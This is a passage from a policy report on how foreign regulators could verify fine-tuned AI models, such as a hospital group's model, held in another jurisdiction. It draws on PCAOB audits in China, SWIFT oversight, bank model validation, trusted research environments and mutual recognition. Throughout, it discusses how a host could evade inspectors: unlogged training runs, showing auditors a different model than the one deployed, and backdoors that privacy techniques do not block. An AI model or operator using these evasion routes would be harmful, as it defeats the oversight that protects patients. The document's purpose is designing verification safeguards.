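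The agreement's text is not public, but summaries from both governments give some details. Davis Polk reported that neither side may redact anything for any reason. Inspectors can view restricted data, such as personal information, but cannot take it away. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* adds that the PCAOB had accepted this view-only arrangement in some other countries. It also reports that PCAOB investigators could bring their own stenographers to make an official English transcript.

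Documents that the PCAOB asks for still go through the Chinese securities regulator, whose officials also "take part in and assist in" interviews. An accountant may be less frank with one of those officials in the room. In the hospital's case, a state official sitting beside the engineers could have the same effect.

Companies could also withhold documents from their auditors. Chinese rules make each listed company responsible for protecting sensitive information, and Davis Polk expected companies to decide for themselves whether what they gave their auditors contained state secrets. An inspector who read every page of the work papers would still not see a withheld document. Similarly, the hospital group could show inspectors its whole training log and run a second training job that it never logged.

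The PCAOB tested the agreement before relying on it. According to a second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, the regulator picked KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told neither the firms nor the authorities about its choices until both sides had signed the agreement. More than 30 staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November.

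The staff concentrated on the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries, because access to easier files would have been little evidence that the obstruction had ended. They started with five audits, three at one firm and two at the other. They then added one audit from each firm in which it had done part of the work for another auditor. They chose an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day.

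The inspectors read thousands of pages. They also asked for copies halfway through and at the end to test whether the authorities would deliver on time, and the authorities met both deadlines. The PCAOB sent its list of witnesses on 22 August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned. It reported that China had not withheld or redacted anything.

If all 30 people stayed for the nine weeks, the visit took 270 person-weeks, or about 34 for each audit. That overstates the inspection work because some staff were investigating possible violations. But at a similar rate, checking all twelve versions of a model that the hospital group retrains monthly would take about nine people working all year. The regulator would have to choose a few versions to check or rely on a resident.

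On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction and said it could issue a new one without waiting a year if China blocked an inspection. Later that month, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

### What inspectors found, and whether access has lasted

In May 2023 the PCAOB published the results. In all four audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen, and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts may still have been accurate, and the rate of seven in eight can't be applied to Chinese audits in general, because the inspectors had picked these audits partly for their risk. The PCAOB said it had found similar problems on first inspections elsewhere. Still, nobody outside could identify these weaknesses while the work papers were closed.

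The PCAOB then fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and its only partner over audit work that included Luckin Coffee. Luckin, a Chinese coffee chain, had admitted inventing sales in 2020.

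By 2025, PCAOB inspectors were in their fourth year in China and Hong Kong and had reported serious findings at every firm, according to *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech by a PCAOB board member. The speech cites 2016 research by Phillip Lamoreaux, which found that foreign firms open to PCAOB inspection did better audits, even where the local regulator was already good. This is an association, and countries that admit inspectors may differ from others in other ways, but it suggests that inspection can add something to competent domestic supervision.

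The same speech described a new difficulty. Most of the approximately 70 companies from mainland China that had listed in the United States so far that year used auditors based outside China. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors under its ordinary powers, but it planned to look closely at the pattern. An access agreement that depends on where the auditor is based gives companies a reason to hire one elsewhere. A rule about fine-tuned models could have a similar loophole if it applied only to the organisation that did the training, since a host could have another company train the model.

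American officials have since become more suspicious. In February, SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched an inspection in Shanghai (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first mainland visit by a PCAOB head since the agreement took effect, and reports that the American side insisted on unchanged standards and continued full access.

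The agreement was therefore still operating after four years, and inspectors were working in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong. Outsiders can't independently confirm that the access is complete, because they can't read the agreement and the PCAOB, which negotiated it, also judges whether China is keeping to it.

### Overseers who can stop a search

The PCAOB can only report and punish after the fact, but a smaller arrangement between the European Union and the United States lets outsiders intervene while the work is going on. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks, and the US Treasury searches some of those messages for evidence of terrorist financing. Under an agreement that took effect in August 2010, an analyst may search the European data only if prior information links the subject to terrorism, and must record the reason.

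Independent overseers read these reasons. The European Commission appoints one, who needs American agreement and an American security clearance, and others represent SWIFT. They can review every search as it happens or afterwards, ask the analyst for more justification, and block a search that seems to break the rules. The European overseer is a foreign appointee working inside a closed government programme, which shows that overseers need not be either foreign visitors or the host's own cleared citizens.

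The Commission's 2014 review counted about 22,800 searches in 17 months, or roughly 45 a day. A small team can read that many short explanations. Nobody could do the same for a hospital model that answers 20,000 questions a day, but a resident auditor could review each new version and block its release until any problems were fixed. Monthly releases would leave enough time for a thorough test.

The power to block also helps when an overseer is not allowed to publish the details. The regulator in country B could know that the resident had held back the May version without reading about a patient's case. It would need regular counts of how many versions the resident had reviewed, questioned and blocked, because a resident who never blocks anything may be seeing only good models or may not be reviewing them.

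The overseers see only the searches that analysts make through the official system. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had been accessing SWIFT's data by another route, and the European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension. The Commission questioned the American government and found no evidence of a breach. The overseers could not have settled the question, because they could not see the agency's other systems. Similarly, a resident overseer at the hospital would see the model that the group had declared, but would need access to the job logs and the live server to look for an undeclared one.

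### How banks check their own models

Banks provide the closest precedent for inspecting a model itself. They use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and these estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold. A bank saves money if its model is too optimistic, so regulators want someone other than the model's builders to check it. In guidance from 2011, American regulators called this "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

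Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied model-risk rules to banks that calculate capital with internal models. A bank must keep an inventory of its models, rank them by risk, and name a senior manager responsible for the whole system. People independent of the developers must validate the models before use and at intervals afterwards. These validators have access that no outsider gets, including the customer data, the code and the model, and can rerun the calculations. Supervisors then examine the model and the validators' work.

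Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of internal models at 65 large banks. Its teams found more than 5,000 shortcomings in models that the banks had validated and supervisors had approved. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure on which capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion, or 12%. Many of the shortcomings were minor or concerned documentation. But overall, the corrections cost the banks money, as one would expect if validators on the banks' payroll had been too lenient.

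A hospital group could appoint a validator under the same arrangement, with country A's health regulator examining the validator's work. This would satisfy the privacy law without any new technology. But country B's regulator would then have to decide whether to trust a foreign supervisor, which is a question of mutual recognition.

### What carries over to fine-tuned models

A credible penalty seems to have done the most to open China's audit files, after more than a decade of negotiation without one had failed. The Chinese securities regulator began handing over documents in April 2022, four months after the finding of obstruction and before any agreement existed. Other explanations are possible, since Chinese companies also wanted foreign capital for reasons unrelated to the Act. Most countries needed no such threat, as more than 20 authorities had already signed agreements. A reluctant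 host needs a reason to cooperate in addition to the lawful procedure that any host needs.

Country B's regulator can threaten to keep the hospital model out of B's hospitals. The larger B's market, the stronger the threat. The hospital group might give up a few foreign customers to avoid an inspection, whereas Chinese companies stood to lose access to the largest stock market in the world.

A defence ministry that tunes a model for its own use and doesn't sell it has no foreign listing to lose, so it can ignore a foreign regulator. Another state could offer inspection of its own models in return, as in arms control, or an ally could make inspection a condition of sharing intelligence systems. The PCAOB's experience gives no guidance on either approach, because its leverage came from companies that wanted a US stock listing.

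Letting inspectors choose their own sample, as they do in financial inspections, would also work well for AI models. The regulator should pick the versions, letters and staff after it arrives, and be able to add to the sample when it finds something of concern, as the PCAOB did when it added an eighth audit. It should start with the models that the group was most reluctant to show.

Unredacted records are only part of what auditors of an AI model need. A financial inspector can spot a missing calculation by reading an accountant's work papers, but nobody can find a backdoor in a model by reading its 70 billion weights. The auditors also need computing time, the right to run their own software and enough freedom to follow up a strange answer. An agreement that copied the PCAOB's terms word for word would let them look at the weights but do almost nothing with them.

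The right to keep evidence is also harder to arrange. PCAOB inspectors took away copies of most documents, but they could view personal information without copying it. In a hospital, nearly all the important evidence is personal information. The auditors could instead leave the evidence in country A, in a sealed store that neither side can open alone, and take home a hash to verify it if someone later challenges the findings.

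The hospital model also changes each month, whereas the accounts in an audit file cover a finished year and stay fixed. An inspector who visits in March therefore learns little about the version in use in June unless every change since has been tracked, for instance by a resident inspector or a sealed machine that logs each file the server loads.

### When a resident stops asking questions

Regulators have long worried about capture, in which inspectors come to serve the organisation they inspect. Bribery is its rarest form. A resident inspector at the hospital depends on the engineers for explanations, hears every day how hard they work, and may hope to get a job with them. Raising a serious problem means months of arguing with people in the next office.

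American bank supervisors have stationed examiners inside banks for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and to their own superiors, and were afraid to speak up.

Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra said she was dismissed because she would not soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. In 2014 journalists published excerpts from about 46 hours of meetings she had secretly recorded. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether the finding was right. The recordings show supervisors discussing at length how gently to raise a concern with Goldman.

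Rotation is the usual remedy, and regulators commonly move examiners to another bank after a few years. Rotation loses some expertise, because a new resident needs months to learn how the group's systems work. The host should not pay residents directly, or should at least pay into a fund that another body controls. Barring residents from working for the host for some years after they leave would remove one temptation, but it would also deter some of the few people who can do the job.

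A visiting team can also recheck a random selection of the resident's approvals without seeing the resident's notes. Suppose the resident approved twelve versions in a year and should have rejected three of them. If the visitors recheck four, the chance that they pick at least one of the three is

1 − (9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 75%.

Residents still have to recognise a fault when they see it. To measure how reliably they do, the regulator could plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy of the model and see whether the resident reports it. The resident would know that such tests happen, but not when. The tests would discourage laziness as well as capture, and the regulator could use the resulting detection rate in judging every other approval.

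### Findings that nobody may publish

Even a diligent auditor is of limited use to outsiders who never learn the result. American law keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls out of the first published report. The board publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems within twelve months, which gives firms a reason to cooperate and improve. A year would be far too long to withhold a finding that a hospital model gives wrong doses, so the regulator would need immediate notice of anything that endangers patients.

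Secrecy can also prevent one overseer from seeing another's work. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, wanted to inspect a report by the data-protection supervisors of Europol, the EU's police agency, about the US Treasury's requests for payment data. She had a legal mandate to examine such documents, but Europol refused because the American government had not consented.

A defence ministry would probably classify the whole audit report, but it might agree in advance to release a few items, such as the date, the hash of the model, the number of tests and a verdict of approved, approved with conditions or rejected. The auditors could add the hash of the classified report, so that a court or parliamentary committee could later check that the report had not been altered.

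The ministry could still stop the auditors from announcing a rejection. The agreement can deal with this by making every approval expire after a month. The auditors could then reject a model by not signing a new statement, and outsiders would treat it as unapproved once the last approval expired. To hide a rejection, the ministry would have to make the auditors sign a false approval. Foreign appointees, like the European overseer in Washington, would find that easier to refuse than citizens whose clearances the ministry controls.

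## How health data environments check models trained on patient records

In an on-premises audit, someone checks the auditors' report for patient data before it leaves, under rules that both sides negotiated for that visit. Medical researchers have a permanent version of this arrangement, called a secure data environment or trusted research environment. It holds patient records, lets approved people analyse them, and releases nothing until trained staff have checked it. If country A has one, the regulator in country B could send it a test to run on the hospital group's model and get checked results back.

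### Code goes in and tables come out

OpenSAFELY is an English platform for research on health records, particularly those of family doctors (GPs). It runs researchers' code on the records and returns tables and graphs, rather than giving researchers a copy of the records.

OpenSAFELY follows the Five Safes, a framework that many health data environments use. Its *Safe data access* lists a question for each: whether the project makes good use of the data (safe projects), whether the researchers have the right training (safe people), how easily someone could identify a patient in the data (safe data), whether technical controls limit access (safe settings), and whether the results could still reveal something about a patient (safe outputs).

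Suppose a researcher wants to use OpenSAFELY to study insulin overdoses. The project needs approval, and the researcher needs accreditation, which comes from a course by Britain's statistics office, according to the Bennett Institute (2023), the Oxford University group behind OpenSAFELY. The researcher then writes the analysis and tests it on randomly generated dummy records. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) explains that researchers have to put their code online before it can run on real records. A public web page lists every job, who requested it and when it ran. The platform runs the code automatically, and the researcher views the summary results on a server inside the secure environment.

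To get any of those results out, the researcher picks the ones the project needs, hides or rounds the risky numbers, and asks to release the results. Two trained checkers review the request and can ask for changes. The platform logs their requests and the researcher's replies. This stage is called Airlock, and the Bennett Institute (2025) notes that many outputs never get through it.

The checks are necessary because even a summary can identify someone, as the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) explains. Suppose one table counts 12 people with HIV in a district and another counts 11 under the age of 90. Each table looks harmless, but subtracting one from the other reveals that someone aged 90 or over has HIV, and the district may have only one resident that old. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022)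 says earlier rule-based tools could not deal with this kind of subtraction. It introduces SACRO, free software that runs routine disclosure checks on tables, plots and statistical models while the researcher works.

### Why a trained model is hard to clear

A checker can read a table of 40 numbers in a few minutes. The hospital's adapter alone has about 84 million numbers if it covers 320 blocks, and no label links any of them to a patient. But the adapter may still be able to reproduce a passage from someone's discharge letter.

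*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that the environments' existing rules for statistical outputs did not deal adequately with trained models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews at British environments that found a lack of both knowledge and tools. Researchers could not take out the models they had trained inside, so other scientists could not reproduce their results.

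medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, thinks large models should stay inside. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that anyone who can train a model in an environment can also test it there, so the findings can leave without the model. This would suit an auditor, who only wants findings. It would not suit a hospital in country B, which would have to send its own patients' details to country A every time a doctor asked the model a question.

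In 2022, a British project called GRAIMATTER published recommendations for models that leave the data environment. The recommendations combine tests for leaks with legal controls on whoever receives the model. The project also helped fund SACRO-ML, the software that Smith and colleagues describe, which checks models before and after training.

### What SACRO-ML tests

Before training, the software checks for settings likely to make a model memorise its data. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. The usual default allows a group of one, which can amount to storing that patient's record. The environment's staff set a minimum group size in a file that researchers cannot edit, and the software warns anyone who goes below it.

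After training, SACRO-ML runs three kinds of attack on the model. Two of them try to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. One compares the model with others trained with and without that record. The other gives the attacker information that a real one would lack, including which records the researcher trained on. The result is a cautious estimate of what future attackers might manage.

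The remaining attack tries to fill in a missing fact. It takes a record with one value removed, such as whether the patient smokes, tries every possible value and sees which one makes the model most confident. If no value stands out, it answers "don't know". Smith and colleagues then calculate

risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly ÷ share of other records guessed correctly.

If the attack succeeds for 12% of the training records and 8% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. The software treats any ratio above 1 as a leak. It compares the two rates because a useful model should sometimes guess correctly about people outside the training data too, since smoking, for example, is associated with lung disease.

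Smith and colleagues criticise privacy research for relying on average risk. Suppose an attack on 10,000 records identifies 20 patients with certainty and is right half the time about everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 50.1%, which looks like guessing even though 20 patients have lost their privacy.

Smith and colleagues describe SACRO-ML's attacks but do not report how many leaking models the attacks catch, so it is unclear how well the software works. It was also designed mainly for models that classify rows of a table, such as decision trees and small neural networks. Its attacks can use saved predictions from other kinds of model, but an attack that removes a value from a column cannot be used on a discharge letter, which has no columns. To check a language model, the checkers would also need to enter the opening of real letters and see whether the model reproduces the rest.

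Computing time is less of an obstacle. Training 64 comparison adapters on 50,000 letters, at about 15 GPU-hours each, would take 960 GPU-hours, or five days on a server with eight GPUs. The group would have to repeat this after every monthly retraining.

### Foresight

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on the records of most of England's population. They built it inside the secure data environment of NHS England, which runs the country's health service. Foresight predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the project used Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

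NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers' presentation, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The figures may come from different stages of the work, but an auditor checking the model's origin would need to resolve the discrepancy.

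NHS England removed identifying details from the records, only approved researchers could use them, and both the records and the model had to stay inside the data environment. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing but could not see the data, the model or its outputs. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Centre that records this rich are notoriously hard to de-identify, and that models trained on them should stay under strict NHS control. ZME Science reported that patients who had refused to share their GP records were left out, but that the refusal did not cover records of hospital visits or vaccinations. Nobody could remove a patient's record from the model after training.

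Doctors objected for a different reason. GPs, who are legally responsible for their patients' records, had supplied them for research on Covid-19. In June 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known NHS England was using this data to train an AI model. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

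The dispute was about what counts as Covid research. One of the researchers, Dr Tomlinson, told The Independent that the team was predicting Covid outcomes but also testing whether the model could predict hospitalisation, death and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. A researcher might see that as an ordinary test of how well the model generalises, while a GP who had shared records for Covid research might see it as a new purpose.

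NHS England told Pulse that it had strict governance and controls to keep patients' data secure. In a complaint to the ICO, medConfidential (2025) argued that NHS England could not show that it had met its own decision-making obligations for this use of the data.

The project was still on hold in 2026, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. It also says the ICO found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules, but that NHS England, not the research institute leading the work, was legally responsible for the data. medConfidential is openly hostile to the project, and its account is hard to check because the ICO's report does not appear to be public. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it.

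medConfidential also quotes a paper that the researchers released in August 2026. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had measured its performance. But they had not yet asked to export those results. The output check may therefore have protected patients perfectly well, but it also meant that outsiders had no checked evidence of whether Foresight worked. NHS England's web page nevertheless says that the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits". A regulator that relied on such an environment would need permission for its tests from the start, and a plan for what happens if a dispute over the training data closes the project to everyone, auditors included.

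### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is making secure environments the standard way to reuse health records. Under its regulation on the European Health Data Space, each member state appoints a health data access body, which decides who may use records for purposes other than treating the patient. Article 53 lists the permitted purposes, including research that improves health care, and explicitly counts the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" as part of that research. Article 54 bans other uses, such as advertising or setting someone's insurance premium.

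An approved user receives a data permit and may work on the records only inside a secure processing environment. Article 73 limits entry to people named in the permit and requires measures against copying or removing data. The operator must log what each person does, and the environment must undergo regular inspections, including some by outside auditors.

Users may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each download. Article 73 has no separate rule for trained models, so whether the hospital group could take its model out would probably depend on whether the weights count as personal data. European privacy regulators want authorities to decide that case by case. SACRO-ML's attacks could provide evidence for the decision, but Article 73 does not specify how strong the evidence has to be.

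Most of these rules start to apply in March 2029. By 26 March 2027, member states must name their access bodies and the European Commission must set the technical requirements for the environments. The Portuguese health ministry's digital agency lists further milestones in 2031 and 2035 (SPMS, 2025).

An applicant from outside the EU is eligible only if the Commission confirms that its country has joined the system or gives European applicants similarly open access to its own records. If country A were in the EU and country B were not, B's regulator might be unable to apply.

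### Privacy checks do not test safety

The five questions in the Five Safes are meant to protect the patients whose records went into a model, and none of them covers the patients the model will later advise. An output checker could correctly clear a model that recommends ten times the right dose, because the error doesn't disclose anyone's information. The checker could also block an excellent model because it had memorised one letter from a patient's record.

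Even the strongest privacy technique does not prevent a backdoor. SACRO-ML uses differential privacy in training where it can. This adds carefully measured noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. For a training method *M*, any set *S* of possible models, and two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, the basic guarantee is

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

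With ε = 1, adding one letter can make any outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. This limit grows exponentially with the number of letters, so for 200 letters it is e²⁰⁰, which is no limit in practice. The guarantee would protect a patient with one letter in the dataset, but it would not stop someone from planting a backdoor with 200.

Britain deals with the safety of medical AI separately. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs a testing programme called AI Airlock, which is unrelated to OpenSAFELY's Airlock. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026) reports that the programme is entering its third phase and that the government plans to monitor medical AI throughout its use.

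### Sending a test from country B

A secure environment can still be a good place to run a safety test if someone supplies the test. Suppose a public body in country A, independent of the hospital group, runs such an environment. The group deposits its model there, and the staff record the model's hash. The regulator in country B develops its test there using the base model, which contains none of the group's patient records and so serves the same purpose as OpenSAFELY's dummy data. The regulator then sends the questions and scoring program to the environment, where the staff run the test and check the results before releasing them.

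Two of the usual rules would need to change. OpenSAFELY's users have to publish their code. If the regulator also had to publish everything it ran, the group could train on the test questions. The regulator could instead publish the scoring program and keep the questions in a separate, unpublished file, but the environment's staff might still read them unless the test ran in an enclave.

The other problem is that environments commonly hide low counts, since a count of three may point to three identifiable people. But a safety test is largely a search for rare failures, and the regulator would need to know if the model recommended a fatal dose in 3 of 30,000 answers. When the regulator has invented the questions, those three answers don't describe real patients, so the checkers can release the number. The two sides should agree on this before the test.

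The regulator will also want to read some of the answers. If two checkers each spend three minutes on every answer, clearing 500 for release takes 50 hours of work, and clearing 30,000 takes 3,000 hours. It makes more sense to release only the answers that failed, plus a small random sample of the rest so the regulator can check the scoring for mistakes.

The environment also provides real cases, which the regulator's own questions cannot. The test program could give the model the notes of 1,000 past patients and compare its suggested doses with those the doctors chose, and only the totals would leave the environment. The doctors may have been wrong in some cases, so a clinician inside the environment should review the disagreements.

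MedPerf, an open framework for testing medical AI, can organise this kind of test across several hospitals. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) explains that the organiser registers a benchmark made up of containers (self-contained software packages) that prepare the data, supply reference models and calculate the scores. After an administrator approves the benchmark, each hospital runs it on its own records. MedPerf does not train models. It also cannot fully translate between hospitals' record formats, so each benchmark needs its own software to prepare the data.

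For the hospital model, MedPerf could send the weights to hospitals in country A that took no part in the training. Testing it there would show whether the model works outside the group's wards. Hospitals in country B could not take part while the weights have to stay in A, so the regulator would still need its own questions.

Under this arrangement, the regulator relies on a public body in country A rather than on the group. That helps a great deal if the host is careless, because the body's staff keep their own record of which file they tested. It does not stop a deceptive group from running a different model for its doctors, so the identity check is still necessary. The state might also pressure the staff if it wanted the model to sell abroad.

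The regulator should also find out who runs the environment. Article 72 of the European Union's regulation lets a member state designate a hospital as a "trusted health data holder", which provides access through its own secure environment. If the hospital group had that status, the test might run on the audited organisation's own machines.

The group could also train the model in an environment that someone else runs. The operator's logs would then be independent evidence of which records the group used, as long as the environment kept its projects separate. medConfidential claims that the Foresight researchers could access every dataset their institute held there. If so, no one could tell from access rights alone which datasets they had used. European operators must keep access logs for at least a year, but a backdoor could be discovered after that, so the regulator should ask them to keep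 the logs longer.

European law would not force the group to cooperate, because trained models are not among the types of data that Article 51 requires hospitals to make available. A health data request, which provides statistics but not access to the records, could also take too long. The access body has three months to assess it and, where possible, another three to answer, and by then the group would have retrained its model six times. A data permit can last up to ten years, so the regulator would do better to apply for one that covers tests of every new version.

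## Mutual recognition of another country's audit

Whoever audits the hospital group's model inside country A will work under A's law, and often for A's government. The regulator in country B then has to decide whether to accept that audit in place of its own. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one authority accepts another's inspections or tests. Governments have relied on such agreements for decades in chemicals, medicines and computer security.

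### How one authority comes to rely on another

The European Union and the United States both require medicine factories to follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on cleanliness, records and quality control. A factory in Italy that sold to both markets used to receive Italian inspectors and then American ones, who asked for much the same records. Under the current agreement, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can read the Italian report instead of sending a team.

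To reach mutual recognition, the US and the EU first compared their rules. The wording could differ as long as the requirements for factories were the same. Each side then assessed the other's inspectors. The FDA examined conflict-of-interest rules, training and past reports, and from 2014 it observed the audits that EU countries carry out on one another's inspectorates. It judged each country separately. Recognised authorities now exchange reports and warn each other about dangerous products. Each side can still inspect a factory itself, and can suspend its recognition of an authority whose standards fall.

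The US and the EU took about twenty years to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. They signed a first agreement in 1998, but its three-year trial period for medicines ended before they had finished assessing each other, and the medicines section was never used. A revised version took effect in November 2017, when the FDA recognised eight national authorities. It recognised the last of the then 28 EU members' authorities in July 2019. The agreement still excludes human blood, tissues and organs. Recognition took this long even though the two sides had similar rules and no state secrets to protect, so a regulator that wants to rely on another country's AI auditor should expect the arrangement to take a long time to set up.

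When private firms inspect, governments usually add accreditation. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory or certification firm is competent and impartial, and accreditation bodies from different countries check one another. This lets a government accept a report from a firm it has never visited, but it puts two more organisations between that government and the model.

### Results, inspections, certificates and whole regimes

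Recognition agreements differ in how much of the decision they hand over.

| What country B accepts | Precedent | What B still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | OECD agreement on laboratory studies | Whether the result is good enough |
| An inspection | EU–US agreement on medicine factories | Whether the findings justify action |
| A certificate | Common Criteria for computer security | Whether the certified product suits its purpose |
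| A regulatory regime | EU equivalence decisions in finance | Whether the regime is still equivalent |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. A chemical company that tests a pesticide on rats in one member country can use the study in all the other member countries, provided the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. Those principles grew out of the discovery by American investigators in the 1970s that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had fabricated animal studies. The principles require a written plan before the study starts, a quality-assurance team independent of the people running it, and an archive complete enough for an inspector to reconstruct the study.

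More than 40 countries take part in the system, including some outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil. In 2019 the OECD estimated that it saves governments and companies over €309 million a year. That figure depends on how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated, which nobody can observe directly. Countries accept only each other's test data, so each can still ban a chemical that another allows.

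If country B accepted country A's test result for the hospital model, it would trust A's finding that the model recommended a fatal dose in 3 of 30,000 answers, then decide for itself whether 3 is too many. If B accepted a certificate marked only "approved", it would also be accepting A's judgment that 3 is not too many.

Certificates can also cover less than buyers assume. The French company PIP sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which had checked PIP's quality system and design file. PIP was secretly filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. It knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. By the time French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifying firms had no general duty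 to make surprise visits or test the devices, although they had to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements. European rules now require unannounced audits. A deceptive hospital group could similarly exploit a certificate by showing the auditor tidy procedures and a different model from the one it uses.

### The ceiling in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for judging the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product, and a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, dates the first worldwide recognition arrangement to May 2000 and its replacement to September 2014. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Jordan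 and Belgium joined in December 2024, bringing membership to 33 countries. Cyprus joined in July 2025, its Digital Security Authority announced.

Those three countries joined as "consuming" participants, which accept certificates but do not issue any that others must recognise. An authority that wants to issue such certificates must pass a shadow certification, in which experts from other members follow its work. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Operating Procedures* (2004) require each expert to have spent at least two years as a certifier, and provide for a two-week visit after the experts have studied the authority's policies.

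Evaluations come in seven assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. The original arrangement covered certificates up to level 4. Since 2014, as BSI explains, members have had to recognise them only up to level 2, unless the evaluation followed detailed requirements that members wrote together for that type of product. Evaluators do not have to examine source code below level 4. Countries therefore accept one another's lighter checks fairly readily but want a shared, specific method before they accept the deeper ones, which in the hospital's case are the most likely to find a backdoor.

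A smaller group of European countries also recognised higher levels, especially for smart cards. In 2017 researchers discovered that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, certified above level 4, generated encryption keys that an attacker could break. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. Because of mutual recognition, one laboratory's failure to find the flaw affected every country that relied on its work. Separate evaluations might have caught it.

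The arrangement also lets a member refuse, on national-security grounds, to recognise a certificate for a product it wants to use to protect classified information. Even close allies with a common standard thus keep the right to check such products themselves, and a defence ministry should expect other states to treat its AI audits the same way.

### Equivalence that lapsed for political reasons

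In finance, the EU can declare a foreign country's whole regime equivalent to its own. It usually makes this decision alone and can reverse it alone.

EU rules require investment firms to trade many shares on exchanges in the EU or in a country with equivalent rules. In December 2017 the European Commission recognised Switzerland's exchanges for one year. It later extended this by six months, then let the recognition lapse on 30 June 2019. The Commission had tied the extension to progress on a broader treaty between the two sides, and the talks had stalled. It had not found that Switzerland supervised its exchanges any worse. Switzerland retaliated by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares, and most of that trading moved to Zurich.

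The Commission has also ended equivalence on regulatory grounds. That same summer it withdrew its recognition of rules for credit-rating agencies in five countries, including Canada and Australia, because those rules had not kept up with stricter European requirements. The Swiss dispute later spread to medical devices, when the EU declined in May 2021 to update its agreement with Switzerland on them and Swiss manufacturers immediately lost their easy access to the EU market.

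If hospitals in country B depend on country A's model, an abrupt suspension could harm patients who have nothing to do with the dispute. An agreement should specify which failures justify suspension and how long doctors may keep using the last approved version.

### What exists for AI

Article 39 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal basis for recognising a foreign AI auditor. It allows an assessment body established in a non-EU country to do the work of a "notified body", which checks certain high-risk AI systems before sale. The EU must first conclude an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements on independence and competence or an equivalent standard. The foreign body would still check systems against EU rules rather than those of its own country.

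This could matter a great deal in a closed jurisdiction. The Act entitles notified bodies to full access to the training and test data and, as a last resort, to the trained model and its parameters. A firm from country B could not use those rights in country A if A's law kept it out. A body established in A might be able to, and it could then report to B in the form B's rules require, as long as A let the report leave the country.

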